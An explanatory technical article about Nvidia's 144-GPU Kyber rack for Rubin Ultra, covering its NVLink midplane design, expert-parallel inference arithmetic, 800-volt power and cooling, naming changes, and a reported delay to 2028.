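# Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra and its reported delay to 2028

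## What is a rack-scale AI computer, and why put more chips in one?

Kyber is a server rack that Nvidia designed to run 144 of its Rubin Ultra processors as one computer. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a delay from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

A rack is a tall cabinet of servers. In most data centres, those servers are separate computers that share power and cooling. In a rack-scale AI computer, the links between the processors are fast enough for software to treat the whole cabinet as one very large processor. Companies build these machines because the largest AI models don't fit in a single processor's memory. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters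 (the numbers a model learns in training), and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Operators split models of this size over many processors, which then have to exchange intermediate results repeatedly for every word the model writes.

### Packages, dies and two kinds of network

The processors are GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics. A *die* is a single piece of processor silicon, and chipmaking equipment can print one only up to a certain size. Nvidia therefore builds Rubin, its 2026 GPU, from two dies of that maximum size, mounted side by side with eight stacks of memory. The finished module is called a *package*, which is what "GPU" normally means. One Rubin package holds up to 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Aubrey's technical article for Nvidia, *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

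NVLink is Nvidia's own link between GPUs. Each Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second over it and receive as much at the same time, which Nvidia advertises as a total of 3.6. Every GPU in the rack is connected to every switch chip, so data passes through just one switch on its way to any other GPU. GPUs joined this way form a *scale-up domain*, in which each GPU can read and write another's memory directly. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia engineers, describes moving data this way in pieces of 16 bytes.

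Traffic that leaves the domain goes through a network card onto the *scale-out network*, which uses Ethernet or InfiniBand (a standard common in supercomputers) and can connect many thousands of GPUs. Aubrey gives its speed as 1.6 terabits a second for each Rubin GPU. Network engineers quote speeds in bits and for one direction, so this equals 200 gigabytes a second each way, a ninth of NVLink's speed. Xu and colleagues note that delays are also harder to predict on this network because data passes through several stages of switches and competes with other traffic.

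### One model on 72 GPUs, then on 144

The largest open models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Many of their layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Nvidia's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example. That model has 671 billion parameters and 58 such layers, each with 256 experts. In each layer, the router sends each token to eight of these experts, and one additional expert processes every token. Under *expert parallelism*, operators place different experts on different GPUs, so each layer needs two exchanges. *Dispatch* sends the tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts, and *combine* brings the results back.

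The 256 experts don't divide evenly among 72 GPUs, so it helps to keep spare copies of some. DeepSeek kept 32 spare copies when it served the model on 144 older GPUs, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). With the copies, each layer has 288 experts, which is four on each of 72 GPUs or two on each of 144.

Each expert in DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 45 megabytes at one byte per parameter. With 72 GPUs, each GPU has to keep 232 experts across all the layers, or roughly 10.5 gigabytes, and with 144 GPUs it keeps half that. Nvidia points out that the freed memory can go to the KV cache, which stores the working state of users' conversations, so that each GPU serves more requests at once. The saving is small for DeepSeek-R1, at 5 of each GPU's 288 gigabytes. For Kimi K3 it would be about 19 gigabytes.

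The gain in speed probably matters more. To produce the next token, a busy GPU has to read the weights of all its experts from memory. Reading 10.5 gigabytes takes 0.47 milliseconds at Rubin's 22 terabytes a second, and spreading the experts across more GPUs cuts that to 0.24 milliseconds.

However, traffic between GPUs limits how fast they can generate tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper from DeepSeek, estimates this limit by assuming that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time. The GPU sends each token to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, for a total of 6 megabytes per layer. Transferring this takes 121 microseconds over a 400-gigabit InfiniBand card, and 6.7 microseconds over the NVLink of a 72-GPU rack from Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. From these times, the paper derives ceilings of 67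 and about 1,200 tokens a second for each user. The higher ceiling leaves out fixed delays. The two exchanges took Li and colleagues 17 microseconds even with one token per GPU, because the GPUs have to synchronise however little they send.

In the same calculation with Rubin's figures, the 6 megabytes take 3.4 microseconds to travel over NVLink when all 144 GPUs are in one domain. The time is the same with 72 GPUs, because each GPU sends the same amount however many share the work. If the 144 GPUs are split between two racks of 72, half of the experts are in the other rack, so about 3 megabytes per layer have to go through the network card, which takes 15 microseconds. Over 58 layers, the difference adds nearly 0.7 milliseconds per token, more than the 0.24 milliseconds saved on reading memory. The operator would do better to run a separate copy of the model in each rack.

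This rough estimate somewhat overstates the penalty, because DeepSeek's software splits the work into two batches, so that one computes while the other is in transit, and because a larger model saves more reading time. But it does show the purpose of a 144-GPU domain, which is to let an operator spread the experts across more GPUs without the delays of the slow network.

Engineers already work by this rule. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's training software, advises users to keep expert parallelism inside the NVLink domain, along with tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications between GPUs. For scaling beyond the domain, it recommends pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds different layers and passes only its final result to the next group. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's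 72-GPU racks, software without information about which GPUs share a rack can scatter a group of experts across several racks, and the traffic then falls back to InfiniBand without any warning.

Training a very large model requires more than one domain in any case, because each parameter needs several times its own size in memory for gradients and other bookkeeping. Xu and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least six Blackwell B200 GPUs to hold its weights and 45 to hold its training state. The training figure matches a calculation that assumes 16 bytes per parameter and 80% usable memory. On the same assumptions, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 195 Rubin GPUs, more than the 144 in one domain. Finishing the training in a reasonable time takes thousands.

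### Where a larger domain stops helping

Measurements on up to 72 GPUs mostly favour the larger domain. Li and colleagues spread the 384 experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over eight GPUs and then over 64 in the same rack. With 128 tokens per GPU, the time for one layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. Nvidia reports up to 1.8 times the output per GPU with experts spread over 32 GPUs instead of eight. SemiAnalysis' *Wide expert parallelism* reports that a 72-GPU rack reaches up to 4.4 times the output per GPU of eight-GPU servers on DeepSeek-R1, at 125 tokens a second for each user. The Nvidia and SemiAnalysis figures are best cases, at speeds that suit the rack.

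In the same experiments, Li and colleagues found no gain from using more GPUs when each had only one token. The layer took 35 microseconds on eight GPUs and 37 on 64. Each GPU has to load only a handful of experts in that case, however widely the experts are spread. They also expect no gain at very large batches, because arithmetic then takes most of the time and each GPU has the same amount of it to do. With 16 tokens per GPU, going beyond 32 GPUs brought little further improvement. Nvidia adds that smaller models with fewer experts benefit less, since the extra communication can outweigh the benefit of loading less from memory.

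The evidence for the step from 72 to 144 comes from models and simulations, and it is less encouraging. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulates a 256-GPU training run of a DeepSeek model. Increasing the domain size from four GPUs to 32, with faster links as well, raised the share of communication that could overlap with computation from 53% to 79%. Increasing it to 128, with the bandwidth doubled again, raised that share only to 81%. At least part of the reason is that a larger domain helps only if the software spreads its work over larger groups, and this run spread its experts over groups of 32 GPUs, which already fit in a domain of 32.

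*The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes a delay that more bandwidth cannot remove. GPUs doing identical work finish at slightly different times, and a joint exchange cannot end until the last one arrives. The more GPUs take part, the later the slowest one tends to be. In domains of eight GPUs, this waiting took up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism. By the paper's model, going from 72 to 144 GPUs adds as much communication time as doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes a second would remove. The measurements come from training runs on older and much smaller domains, though the model's predictions were also checked against a 128-GPU job. The result applies to jobs that use the entire domain for each exchange. An operator can divide a 144-GPU rack into smaller groups, but doing so gives up most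 of the reason for buying it.

### The Oberon rack and its copper cables

Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, was introduced with Blackwell, is also used for Rubin, and connects 72 GPUs over NVLink. It holds its electronics in horizontal trays: 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each and, in the Rubin version, nine switch trays with four NVLink switch chips each. All the trays plug into a backplane of copper cables at the rear, which carries the NVLink traffic. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), puts the number of cables at about five thousand. Each GPU uses 72 differential pairs (two matched wires that together carry one signal), which makes 5,184 pairs for the rack.

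Rubin doubled the bandwidth without adding cables by having its chips send in both directions at once over the same pair of wires. Each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives. Without this method, the backplane would have needed ten thousand cables, and Chu and colleagues say that five thousand had already caused reliability problems in Blackwell racks. Kyber mounts its compute units upright and replaces the cables with a large circuit board called the midplane.

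Optical fibre would carry the signals much farther, but it needs a device at each end to convert between electricity and light. In most data centres this is a plug-in transceiver, which contains a laser and usually a signal-processing chip. Transceivers add cost, draw power and can break. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, another SemiAnalysis report, describe a 576-GPU Blackwell concept in which plug-in optics raised the cost of parts so much that the system made no economic sense. According to Aubrey, Nvidia's newest Ethernet switches are about five times more power-efficient when the optics are built into the switch itself, known as co-packaged optics, than when they sit in plug-in modules. A passive copper cable has no laser or chip and needs no power of its own. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia's policy is to use copper wherever possible and optics only where copper won't work.

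Distance limits how many GPUs copper can connect. At high frequencies, current flows mostly near the surface of the conductor, where resistance and any roughness waste energy. The insulation turns part of the signal into heat, every connector or change of layer reflects some of it, and neighbouring lines interfere with one another. These losses grow with the data rate, so each faster generation of links makes the same distance harder to cover. Chu and colleagues put the reach of Rubin's backplane at a metre or more. To enlarge the domain and keep copper, Nvidia has to pack more GPUs into about the same space, and Patel and colleagues think 144 in one rack is close to the most that copper can connect.

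### The order of generations, and what "NVL" counts

In March 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang presented a roadmap that scheduled Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, as GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* reported. Rubin has kept to that schedule. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin NVL72, the Oberon rack with Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, had shipped.

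The number after "NVL" gives the size of the scale-up domain, but Nvidia has changed what it counts. Blackwell's NVL72 had 72 packages. In 2025 Nvidia began counting dies instead, so the Rubin rack, which also has 72 packages, became "NVL144". Nvidia went back to counting packages in December 2025. The name of the 144-GPU Rubin Ultra system changed in the same way. heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains that its first name, NVL576, came from 144 packages of four dies each.

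| Name | Machine | Packages | Number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | One Oberon rack, Blackwell | 72 | Packages |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | One Oberon rack, Rubin | 72 | Dies |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (current name) | One Oberon rack, Rubin | 72 | Packages |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2025 name) | One Kyber rack | 144 | Dies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (current name) | One Kyber rack | 144 | Packages |
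| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (since March 2026) | Eight Oberon racks with optical links between them | 576 | Packages |

In articles from 2025, "NVL144" therefore usually refers to the Oberon rack that has now shipped, while in articles from the summer of 2026 it refers to Kyber.

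## What is inside a Kyber NVL144 rack?

Nvidia showed a prototype of Kyber at its GTC conference in March 2025 and a redesigned version at GTC in March 2026. In *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD*, a post for the 2026 conference, Nvidia said that Kyber would arrive with Rubin Ultra as a standalone 144-GPU system, and that customers could also buy Rubin Ultra in 72-GPU racks. The post gives almost no hardware details, so the best descriptions come from people who examined the racks on display.

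### Compute blades in front, switches behind

The 2026 rack contains two frames, one above the other, which SemiAnalysis calls canisters and Nvidia calls chassis. Eighteen compute blades slide upright into the front of each canister, "like books on a shelf", as Nvidia put it in an October 2025 blog post. According to Patel and colleagues, each blade carries four Rubin Ultra GPUs and two Vera CPUs, so the rack's 36 blades hold 144 GPUs and 72 CPUs. Each canister holds 72 GPUs, as many as a whole Oberon rack.

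Nvidia also planned to make each GPU larger. heise online describes Rubin Ultra as having four dies of 800 square millimetres each and 16 stacks of memory per package, twice as many of both as Rubin. The memory totals one terabyte per package. The full rack would perform 15 exaflops (15 billion billion calculations a second) in a four-bit number format. In *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*, Shilov expects at least four times the performance of the Rubin rack, because the number of packages and the dies per package both double. Later reports describe a Rubin Ultra with only two dies, which would roughly halve the expected performance.

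The hardware Nvidia displayed was not final. When Huang held up a blade on stage in 2026, covers hid the spaces for the GPUs, and heise online presumed that no finished samples existed. Patel and colleagues describe the displayed parts as prototypes for Rubin that Nvidia would redo for Rubin Ultra.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, photographed the Kyber displays at both conferences. In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) notes that the CPUs' memory modules and the voltage regulators take up much of the space on the new blade. Each blade also has four solid-state drives, or 144 in the rack. Lockwood saw what looked like four network chips connected to unusually small ports on the front, plus a bigger chip with two larger ports, and could not tell whether to count two network cards per blade or four. Shilov notes that the blade has almost no cables. This makes assembly easier, but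 it could also mean that Nvidia will sell complete blades and leave its manufacturing partners little to do except assemble racks.

Each canister has a midplane at the back. The compute blades plug into one side of this board and the NVLink switch blades into the other. Each switch blade is tall enough to reach both midplanes, which joins the two canisters into one domain.

Sources disagree on the number of switch blades. Patel and colleagues give 12, with six switch chips on each, for a total of 72 chips. Lockwood also counted six chips on a blade but guessed that the rack would need only six blades, or 36 chips. The bandwidth figures support 12 blades. Each Rubin-generation GPU can send 1.8 terabytes (14.4 terabits) a second over NVLink, so 144 GPUs can send about 2,074 terabits a second. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of one switch chip at 28.8 terabits a second in each direction,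 so the rack would need 72 chips, or 12 blades, to carry that traffic. The Rubin version of Oberon has the same ratio, with 36 chips for 72 GPUs.

Six blades would be enough if the new switch chip had twice the capacity of the old one. Lockwood assumes that it has twice the ports. Patel and colleagues say that all the evidence from suppliers indicates an unchanged chip, but they find this illogical and believe that Nvidia will double its capacity. Twelve blades is the better-supported number for the design on display, and it also fits the 2025 prototype. That rack had 24 switch blades of half the height, and a reader of Lockwood's notes worked out that each held three chips, which again makes 72 chips.

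The number of switch blades matters for repairs, because a technician has to replace a whole blade when one of its chips fails. Removing a blade takes away 17% of the rack's NVLink bandwidth on Lockwood's count, or about 8% if there are 12 blades. Nvidia has said that Rubin Ultra will keep running with some switches out of action, but operators will still have to stock expensive spare blades, each with six switch chips.

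### What changed after the 2025 prototype

The first Kyber prototype had four canisters instead of two. The table combines counts from Lockwood's notes and from Patel et al., and uses Patel et al.'s figures where the two disagree.

| Part | March 2025 prototype | March 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Canisters | 4 | 2 |
| Compute blades | 72 | 36 |
| GPU packages per blade | 2 | 4 |
| GPU packages in the rack | 144 | 144 |
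| CPUs in the rack | 144 | 72 |
| Solid-state drives in the rack | 288 | 144 |
| Switch blades | 24 | 12 |
| Contacts on the midplane | Pins | Sockets |

Lockwood concluded that Kyber had become half as dense. The number of blades halved, but whether the number of GPUs did too depends on what the 2025 blades contained. The rack Nvidia announced that year had 576 dies across 72 blades, which is eight dies per blade, or two packages of four. Tom's Hardware also reported eight per blade in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*.

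Lockwood photographed a blade on display with four GPU cold plates (metal blocks that carry coolant across a chip), next to a placard that read "up to 16 GPUs". Four packages of four dies would make 16, but a rack full of such blades would have had 288 packages, twice what Nvidia had announced. The blade may have been built around ordinary Rubin GPUs, which have two dies each. Four of those would make eight dies, the same as two four-die packages, but this doesn't explain the placard. Since Nvidia never announced a 288-package rack, it is more likely that the total stayed at 144 and that Nvidia put twice as many packages on each blade.

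On this reading, the redesign halved the number of CPUs and drives that accompany each GPU. (heise online gives 72 CPUs for the 2025 concept as well, but the blade in Lockwood's photographs has two CPU cold plates, which makes 144 for the rack.) It also reduced the network bandwidth per GPU. The 2025 blade had four large ports, probably for links of 1.6 terabits a second. Across 72 blades, these would total 115 terabytes a second counting both directions, matching the figure in Nvidia's 2025 specifications, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Each GPU would have had two such links. Even if all four small ports on the 2026 blade run at that speed, each GPU now has one, which gives it the same network bandwidth as Rubin.

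NVLink bandwidth fell by more. The 2025 specifications list 1.5 petabytes a second for the rack, or more than 10 terabytes a second for each package. Shilov reports that the new generation of NVLink will stay at Rubin's 3.6 terabytes a second per package. The total for 144 GPUs would be about 0.52 petabytes a second, roughly a third of the original plan. Kyber would still double the number of GPUs that can communicate directly, but each would do so no faster than in the rack Nvidia sells today.

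The change from pins to sockets on the midplane makes the rack easier to maintain. Lockwood writes that in Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks, loading a tray too hastily can bend a pin in the backplane, and the operator then has to take the whole rack out of service. In the 2026 Kyber, the fragile switch-side pins are on the removable blade, so a bent pin there should require a new blade but not a new midplane.

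### How NVL576 became NVL144

Nvidia changed the Kyber rack's name when it went back to counting packages instead of dies. In 2025, the rack's current name, NVL144, referred to the Rubin version of Oberon.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*, which covers an October 2025 industry event, mentions a Vera Rubin NVL144 rack and a Kyber rack with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. The 144 and 576 both count dies, so Kyber had four times as many dies as the Rubin rack. It had only twice as many packages.

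Nvidia later edited its blog post about the event. According to a note at the top, the company changed Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72, but the text still describes Kyber as a rack of 576 GPUs. The post now counts packages for the Rubin rack and dies for Kyber, which makes Kyber appear to have eight times as many GPUs.

According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, Nvidia apparently stopped counting dies because this departed too much from the earlier names. This freed "NVL144" for Kyber. Counting packages also lets the name stay the same if the number of dies changes, as it reportedly has for Rubin Ultra.

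### How much power the rack needs, and how to cool it

At the 2025 conference, Huang said each Kyber rack would use 600 kilowatts and contain 2.5 million parts. Nvidia did not repeat or update the power figure in 2026. Lockwood, who thought the number of GPUs had halved, guessed the new rack might need only about 300 kilowatts.

Later estimates are much higher. In *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce expects about 660 kilowatts for a Rubin Ultra rack, compared with 225 for the Rubin rack and 150 for the Blackwell Ultra rack before it. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (2026), a SemiAnalysis report by Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, also gives 660.

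Three hundred kilowatts is too low for a Kyber rack with the four-die chip, because it works out to 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, less than the 3.1 that the Rubin rack uses. These figures include each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and everything else in the rack. At 660 kilowatts, Kyber would use 4.6 kilowatts per GPU, which is plausible for a package with twice as much silicon as Rubin. If Rubin Ultra has only two dies and uses about as much power as Rubin, a rack of 144 would need around 450 kilowatts.

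Nearly all of this power turns into heat. Removing 600 kilowatts from a single cabinet with a coolant that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take about 50 cubic metres of air per second, or about 14 litres of water. Kyber therefore uses liquid to cool everything. In the 2025 prototype, Lockwood found cold plates on the GPUs and CPUs, and copper heat pipes that drew heat even from the drives and optical transceivers.

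Nvidia designs all racks in its MGX family, to which Kyber will belong, for cooling water that enters at 45 degrees. In many climates, outside air can cool the water back down to that temperature, so the data centre needs less power for compressors. Nvidia says this saves enough power, compared with supplying water at 35 degrees, to run up to 10% more Rubin racks on the same power supply.

### Why Kyber needs 800 volts

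Data centres usually distribute alternating current at 415 or 480 volts. In today's racks, power shelves convert it to direct current at about 54 volts, and a thick copper bar called a busbar carries it to the trays. Power equals voltage times current, so a 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,100 amperes at 54 volts, but only 750 at 800 volts. Nvidia rates the liquid-cooled busbar in its existing racks at up to 5,000 amperes, or 270 kilowatts at 54 volts. That is enough for Rubin, but less than half of the 600 kilowatts Huang announced for Kyber.

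High currents waste power because every conductor has some resistance. Pushing a current through a conductor uses up a voltage equal to the current times the resistance, and the heat produced is that voltage times the current, so the loss rises with the square of the current. In a busbar with a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, reducing the current from 11,100 to 750 amperes, a factor of about 15, would cut the heat from about 1,200 watts to less than six, a factor of about 220.

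Engineers use most of this gain to save copper. Making the same bar 15 times thinner would raise its resistance 15-fold, but it would still lose only about 80 watts. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a one-megawatt rack at around 50 volts would need about 200 kilograms of copper busbar.

Space is the other constraint. Today's 72-GPU racks already contain up to eight power shelves. By the same report's estimate, a rack with Kyber's power needs would require 64 rack units of power equipment at the old voltage. That is more than a standard cabinet holds, leaving no room for the computer.

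Nvidia's solution is to move most of the power equipment into a second cabinet nearby, the power rack or "sidecar", which sends 800-volt direct current to Kyber through cables. Its batteries and optional capacitors cover short outages and smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start and stop computing together during training. One model that Lockwood saw in 2026 had seven power shelves of 110 kilowatts each. If one is a spare, as Lockwood assumed, the other six supply 660 kilowatts, the same as the later estimates for Kyber. Bontigui and colleagues expect a power rack to cost $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as the conventional equipment. TrendForce thinks each power rack could supply one or two Rubin Ultra racks, depending on how much backup the customer wants.

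In Kyber, the 800-volt supply runs all the way to the blades. A module on each blade lowers the voltage to about 50, and regulators next to the chips lower it again to less than one volt. Earlier designs put the first step in a separate cabinet, but Bontigui and colleagues now consider that unlikely because it would take up more floor space. They also expect that the arrangement in the Kyber display would prevent the rack from running on ordinary alternating current. A Rubin rack can run on either alternating current or 800 volts, with an extra shelf to convert the 800 volts to 50.

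The change should also save energy, mostly by letting operators remove their central backup supply. In the SemiAnalysis model, 82% of the power that enters a conventional data centre's electrical system reaches the chips. Adding power racks raises this to 83.7%. It rises to 86.5% if the operator also removes the central backup supply, which converts alternating current to direct current and back again, and relies on the batteries in the power racks instead. Bontigui and colleagues expect Google and Meta to do this but most other operators to keep their central backup for now, so many Kyber buyers would get only the smaller part of the saving.

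The higher voltage brings new hazards. Breaking a direct-current circuit can create a sustained, very hot arc. With alternating current, the arc tends to go out by itself because the current passes through zero 100 or 120 times a second, which direct current doesn't do. Work that a technician can do at 48 volts with little protection may require insulated gloves and a face shield at 800 volts. The US electrical code will not fully cover such systems until its 2029 edition at the earliest, and until then operators need local approval for each site.

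Nvidia is keeping Oberon on sale for Rubin Ultra, which is partly a relief to data centre operators. Lockwood notes that some large operators had to take extreme measures to accommodate even the first 72-GPU racks, and thinks offering Rubin Ultra only in a rack of several hundred kilowatts would have severely limited its sales.

### The reported slip of 800-volt power to 2028 or later

A month before it reported the delay to Kyber itself, SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale deployment of Nvidia's "native" 800-volt system could slip from 2027 to beyond 2028, according to *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. "Native" refers to racks such as Kyber that take in 800 volts directly. The brokerage site Longport reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, shipments of power racks that depend on Kyber would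 also move to 2028.

Nvidia reportedly denied this. According to Bu (卜) in *大摩回应SemiAnalysis小作文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, SemiAnalysis published its report on June 9, 2026, and Morgan Stanley analysts rejected it the next day. Their supplier contacts said work on 800-volt power racks was continuing as planned. Nvidia had told an audience in Taipei that the racks would be ready for production in the third quarter of 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected the Taiwanese manufacturer Delta to deliver the first ones to a large North American cloud company in the fourth quarter.

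As Bu points out, these accounts are largely compatible, because being ready for production is not the same as shipping in volume. Morgan Stanley expected small numbers at first because protective devices, certification and safety standards needed more time. Later in June, TrendForce predicted that 800-volt power racks would start as an option for Rubin, spread after Rubin Ultra's launch in the second half of 2027, and become widespread in 2028. TrendForce assumed that Rubin Ultra would arrive on time, and SemiAnalysis expected widespread use later than 2028. The headline of Chen's late-July article puts the start of production in the first quarter of 2027, which is later than the date Nvidia gave in Taipei, although the two dates may refer to different equipment.

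The two sides disagree more clearly about a rival standard that uses two supply lines, one 400 volts above ground and one 400 volts below. Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote its specification together, and SemiAnalysis expects cloud companies to keep using it for their own chips. Morgan Stanley's contacts said the same companies were shifting their development work to Nvidia's 800-volt version.

The June forecast adds little independent evidence that Kyber is delayed. It comes from the same firm as the July report, and operators have no reason to install power racks designed for Kyber before Kyber racks are available. Rubin racks can also use 800-volt power, but at 225 kilowatts they don't need it.

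## How does the midplane connect 144 GPUs?

Kyber's GPUs connect to one another only through switch chips at the back of the rack. Every NVLink transfer therefore passes through a midplane twice, once on the way to a switch chip and once on the way to the receiving GPU. The most detailed public account of this route, published by Patel and colleagues in March 2026, describes prototypes, so details such as connector sizes may change.

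### The route of one signal

When a GPU in the upper half of the rack sends data to a GPU in the lower half, the data first crosses the compute blade to a connector at the rear edge. Each of the blade's four GPUs has its own connector, with room for 80 differential pairs, and NVLink uses 72 of them. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, Huang describes how "those four top NVLink connectors" slide into the midplane as the blade enters the rack.

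Inside the midplane, the signal follows a trace, a flat strip of copper, to a spot behind one of the switch blades, where it leaves through a connector on the opposite face of the board. The connectors on this side are larger, with room for 152 pairs, of which NVLink uses 144.

On the switch blade, a thin copper cable called a flyover cable carries the signal above the circuit board from the connector to the switch chip. According to Patel and colleagues, the distance is too long for traces. A trace loses more of the signal per centimetre than a cable because it is thinner than the cable's wire and surrounded by solid board material. By this point the signal has passed through the compute blade, two connectors and the midplane, so it can't lose much more strength. Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* gives the reach of passive copper cable as about two metres at 100 gigabits a second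 per pair and one metre at 200. Those are targets from an industry standard, and engineers can exceed them with effort. The switch chips sit some way back from the midplane to leave room for the flyover cables.

Nvidia may remove even more circuit board from the route by attaching the cables to the chip's own package instead of to the board near the chip, an arrangement called co-packaged copper. Patel and colleagues describe this as a fallback, but they understand that Nvidia is already telling suppliers to prepare for it.

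The switch chip reads the data, identifies the receiving GPU and sends the data on as a new full-strength signal, so copper only has to carry each signal for half the route. The second half reverses the first, running through a flyover cable, the midplane and a compute blade to the receiving GPU.

In this example, the data came in from the upper midplane and could leave through the lower one because each switch blade has six connectors, three for each midplane, and every switch chip on the blade has cables to all six. A transfer between the two halves of the rack passes through one switch chip, just like a transfer between two GPUs on the same blade.

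### One lane to every switch

A lane is a link that carries 200 gigabits a second in each direction. In Kyber, as in the Rubin rack, each lane needs only one differential pair because the chips at both ends send over it at the same time. A GPU with 72 lanes can send 14.4 terabits a second, and a switch chip with 144 lanes can handle 28.8.

SemiAnalysis counts 72 switch chips in the rack. Each GPU therefore has exactly one lane to every switch chip. All the GPUs can send at full speed at once without overloading the switches, as long as no GPU has to receive more than 14.4 terabits a second.

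To reach full speed, a GPU has to spread each transfer over all its lanes. One megabyte takes 40 microseconds over a single lane. If the GPU splits it into 72 pieces and sends each through a different switch chip, the transfer takes about 0.56 microseconds. Traffic can still queue on the way out of the switches. If two GPUs send to the same destination at once, they share its 72 lanes, and each gets about half the speed.

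Oberon follows the same pattern but uses more wires for each connection. In a conference presentation, NVIDIA (2025) says the Blackwell switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU in the rack. Each port works out to four pairs of wires, two in each direction.

| | Oberon, Blackwell | Oberon, Rubin | Kyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Switch chips | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| Pairs per GPU | 72 | 72 | 72 |
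| Use of each pair | One direction | Both directions | Both directions |
| Pairs between each GPU and each switch chip | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs per switch chip | 288 | 144 | 144 |
| Terabits a second per GPU, each way | 7.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Pairs in the whole rack | 5,184 | 5,184 | 10,368 |

Each GPU in Kyber has only one lane to each switch chip, so all 144 of a chip's lanes are in use and none is left for a 145th GPU. Patel and colleagues describe a concept for joining two Kyber racks with copper into a 288-GPU domain, which suppliers have explored but Nvidia has not announced. It would need a switch chip with more lanes, or a network in which GPUs share some links and some traffic takes a longer route.

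SemiAnalysis suspects that Nvidia will double the capacity of the switch chip. Each GPU would then have two lanes to each of 36 switch chips. The midplanes would still carry the same number of pairs, because that number depends only on the GPUs.

### The pairs on each midplane

Each midplane serves the 72 GPUs of one canister. It connects 72 pairs from each GPU, or 5,184 in total, as many as in Oberon's entire cable backplane.

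Counting from the switch side gives the same total of 5,184 pairs per midplane. Twelve switch blades plug into each midplane with three connectors each, and each connector carries 144 pairs (12 × 3 × 144 = 5,184). Within each switch blade, the six chips have 864 lanes in total, which matches the 864 pairs in its six connectors. Each chip has 24 lanes running to each connector.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count of six connectors is partly a forecast. The blade on display in March had 12. SemiAnalysis expects six in the production version and attributes the difference to less dense parts in the prototype. Twelve connectors with 72 working pairs each would also carry 864 pairs. The forecast of six may rest on the same assumptions as the rest of the arithmetic. The figure of 72 pairs per GPU is better supported, since it also applies to the Rubin rack that Nvidia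 now ships.

Each GPU needs a lane to each of the six chips on all 12 switch blades, so its 72 pairs fan out across the board in 12 groups of six. A GPU at the far left of the canister has six pairs that end behind the switch blade at the far right, and a GPU at the far right has six that run to the far left. With 72 GPUs, the midplane holds 864 of these groups. Traces that cross can't share a layer without touching, which is one reason the board needs so many layers.

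### Why "orthogonal backplane" is a confusing name

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia calls the midplane the "orthogonal backplane". A backplane is normally a board at the rear of a chassis, with all the cards plugged into one side. A midplane is a board in the middle, with cards plugged into both sides. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* explains that engineers moved the board there to shorten the copper between the cards.

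In an orthogonal design, the cards on one side are at right angles to those on the other. If the front cards are vertical and the rear cards horizontal, every front card crosses every rear card, and a connector at each crossing can join the two with almost no wiring in between. Some machines therefore need no midplane. Lockwood gives the example of the Cray EX supercomputer, where the compute blades and switch blades meet at right angles.

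Wallstreetcn similarly describes a 90-degree connection between Kyber's compute trays and switch trays, but both kinds of blade stand upright. According to NVIDIA, Huang told the audience that the compute blade goes in vertically, then said of the switch unit, "This sits also vertically". Lockwood described the 2025 prototype the same way.

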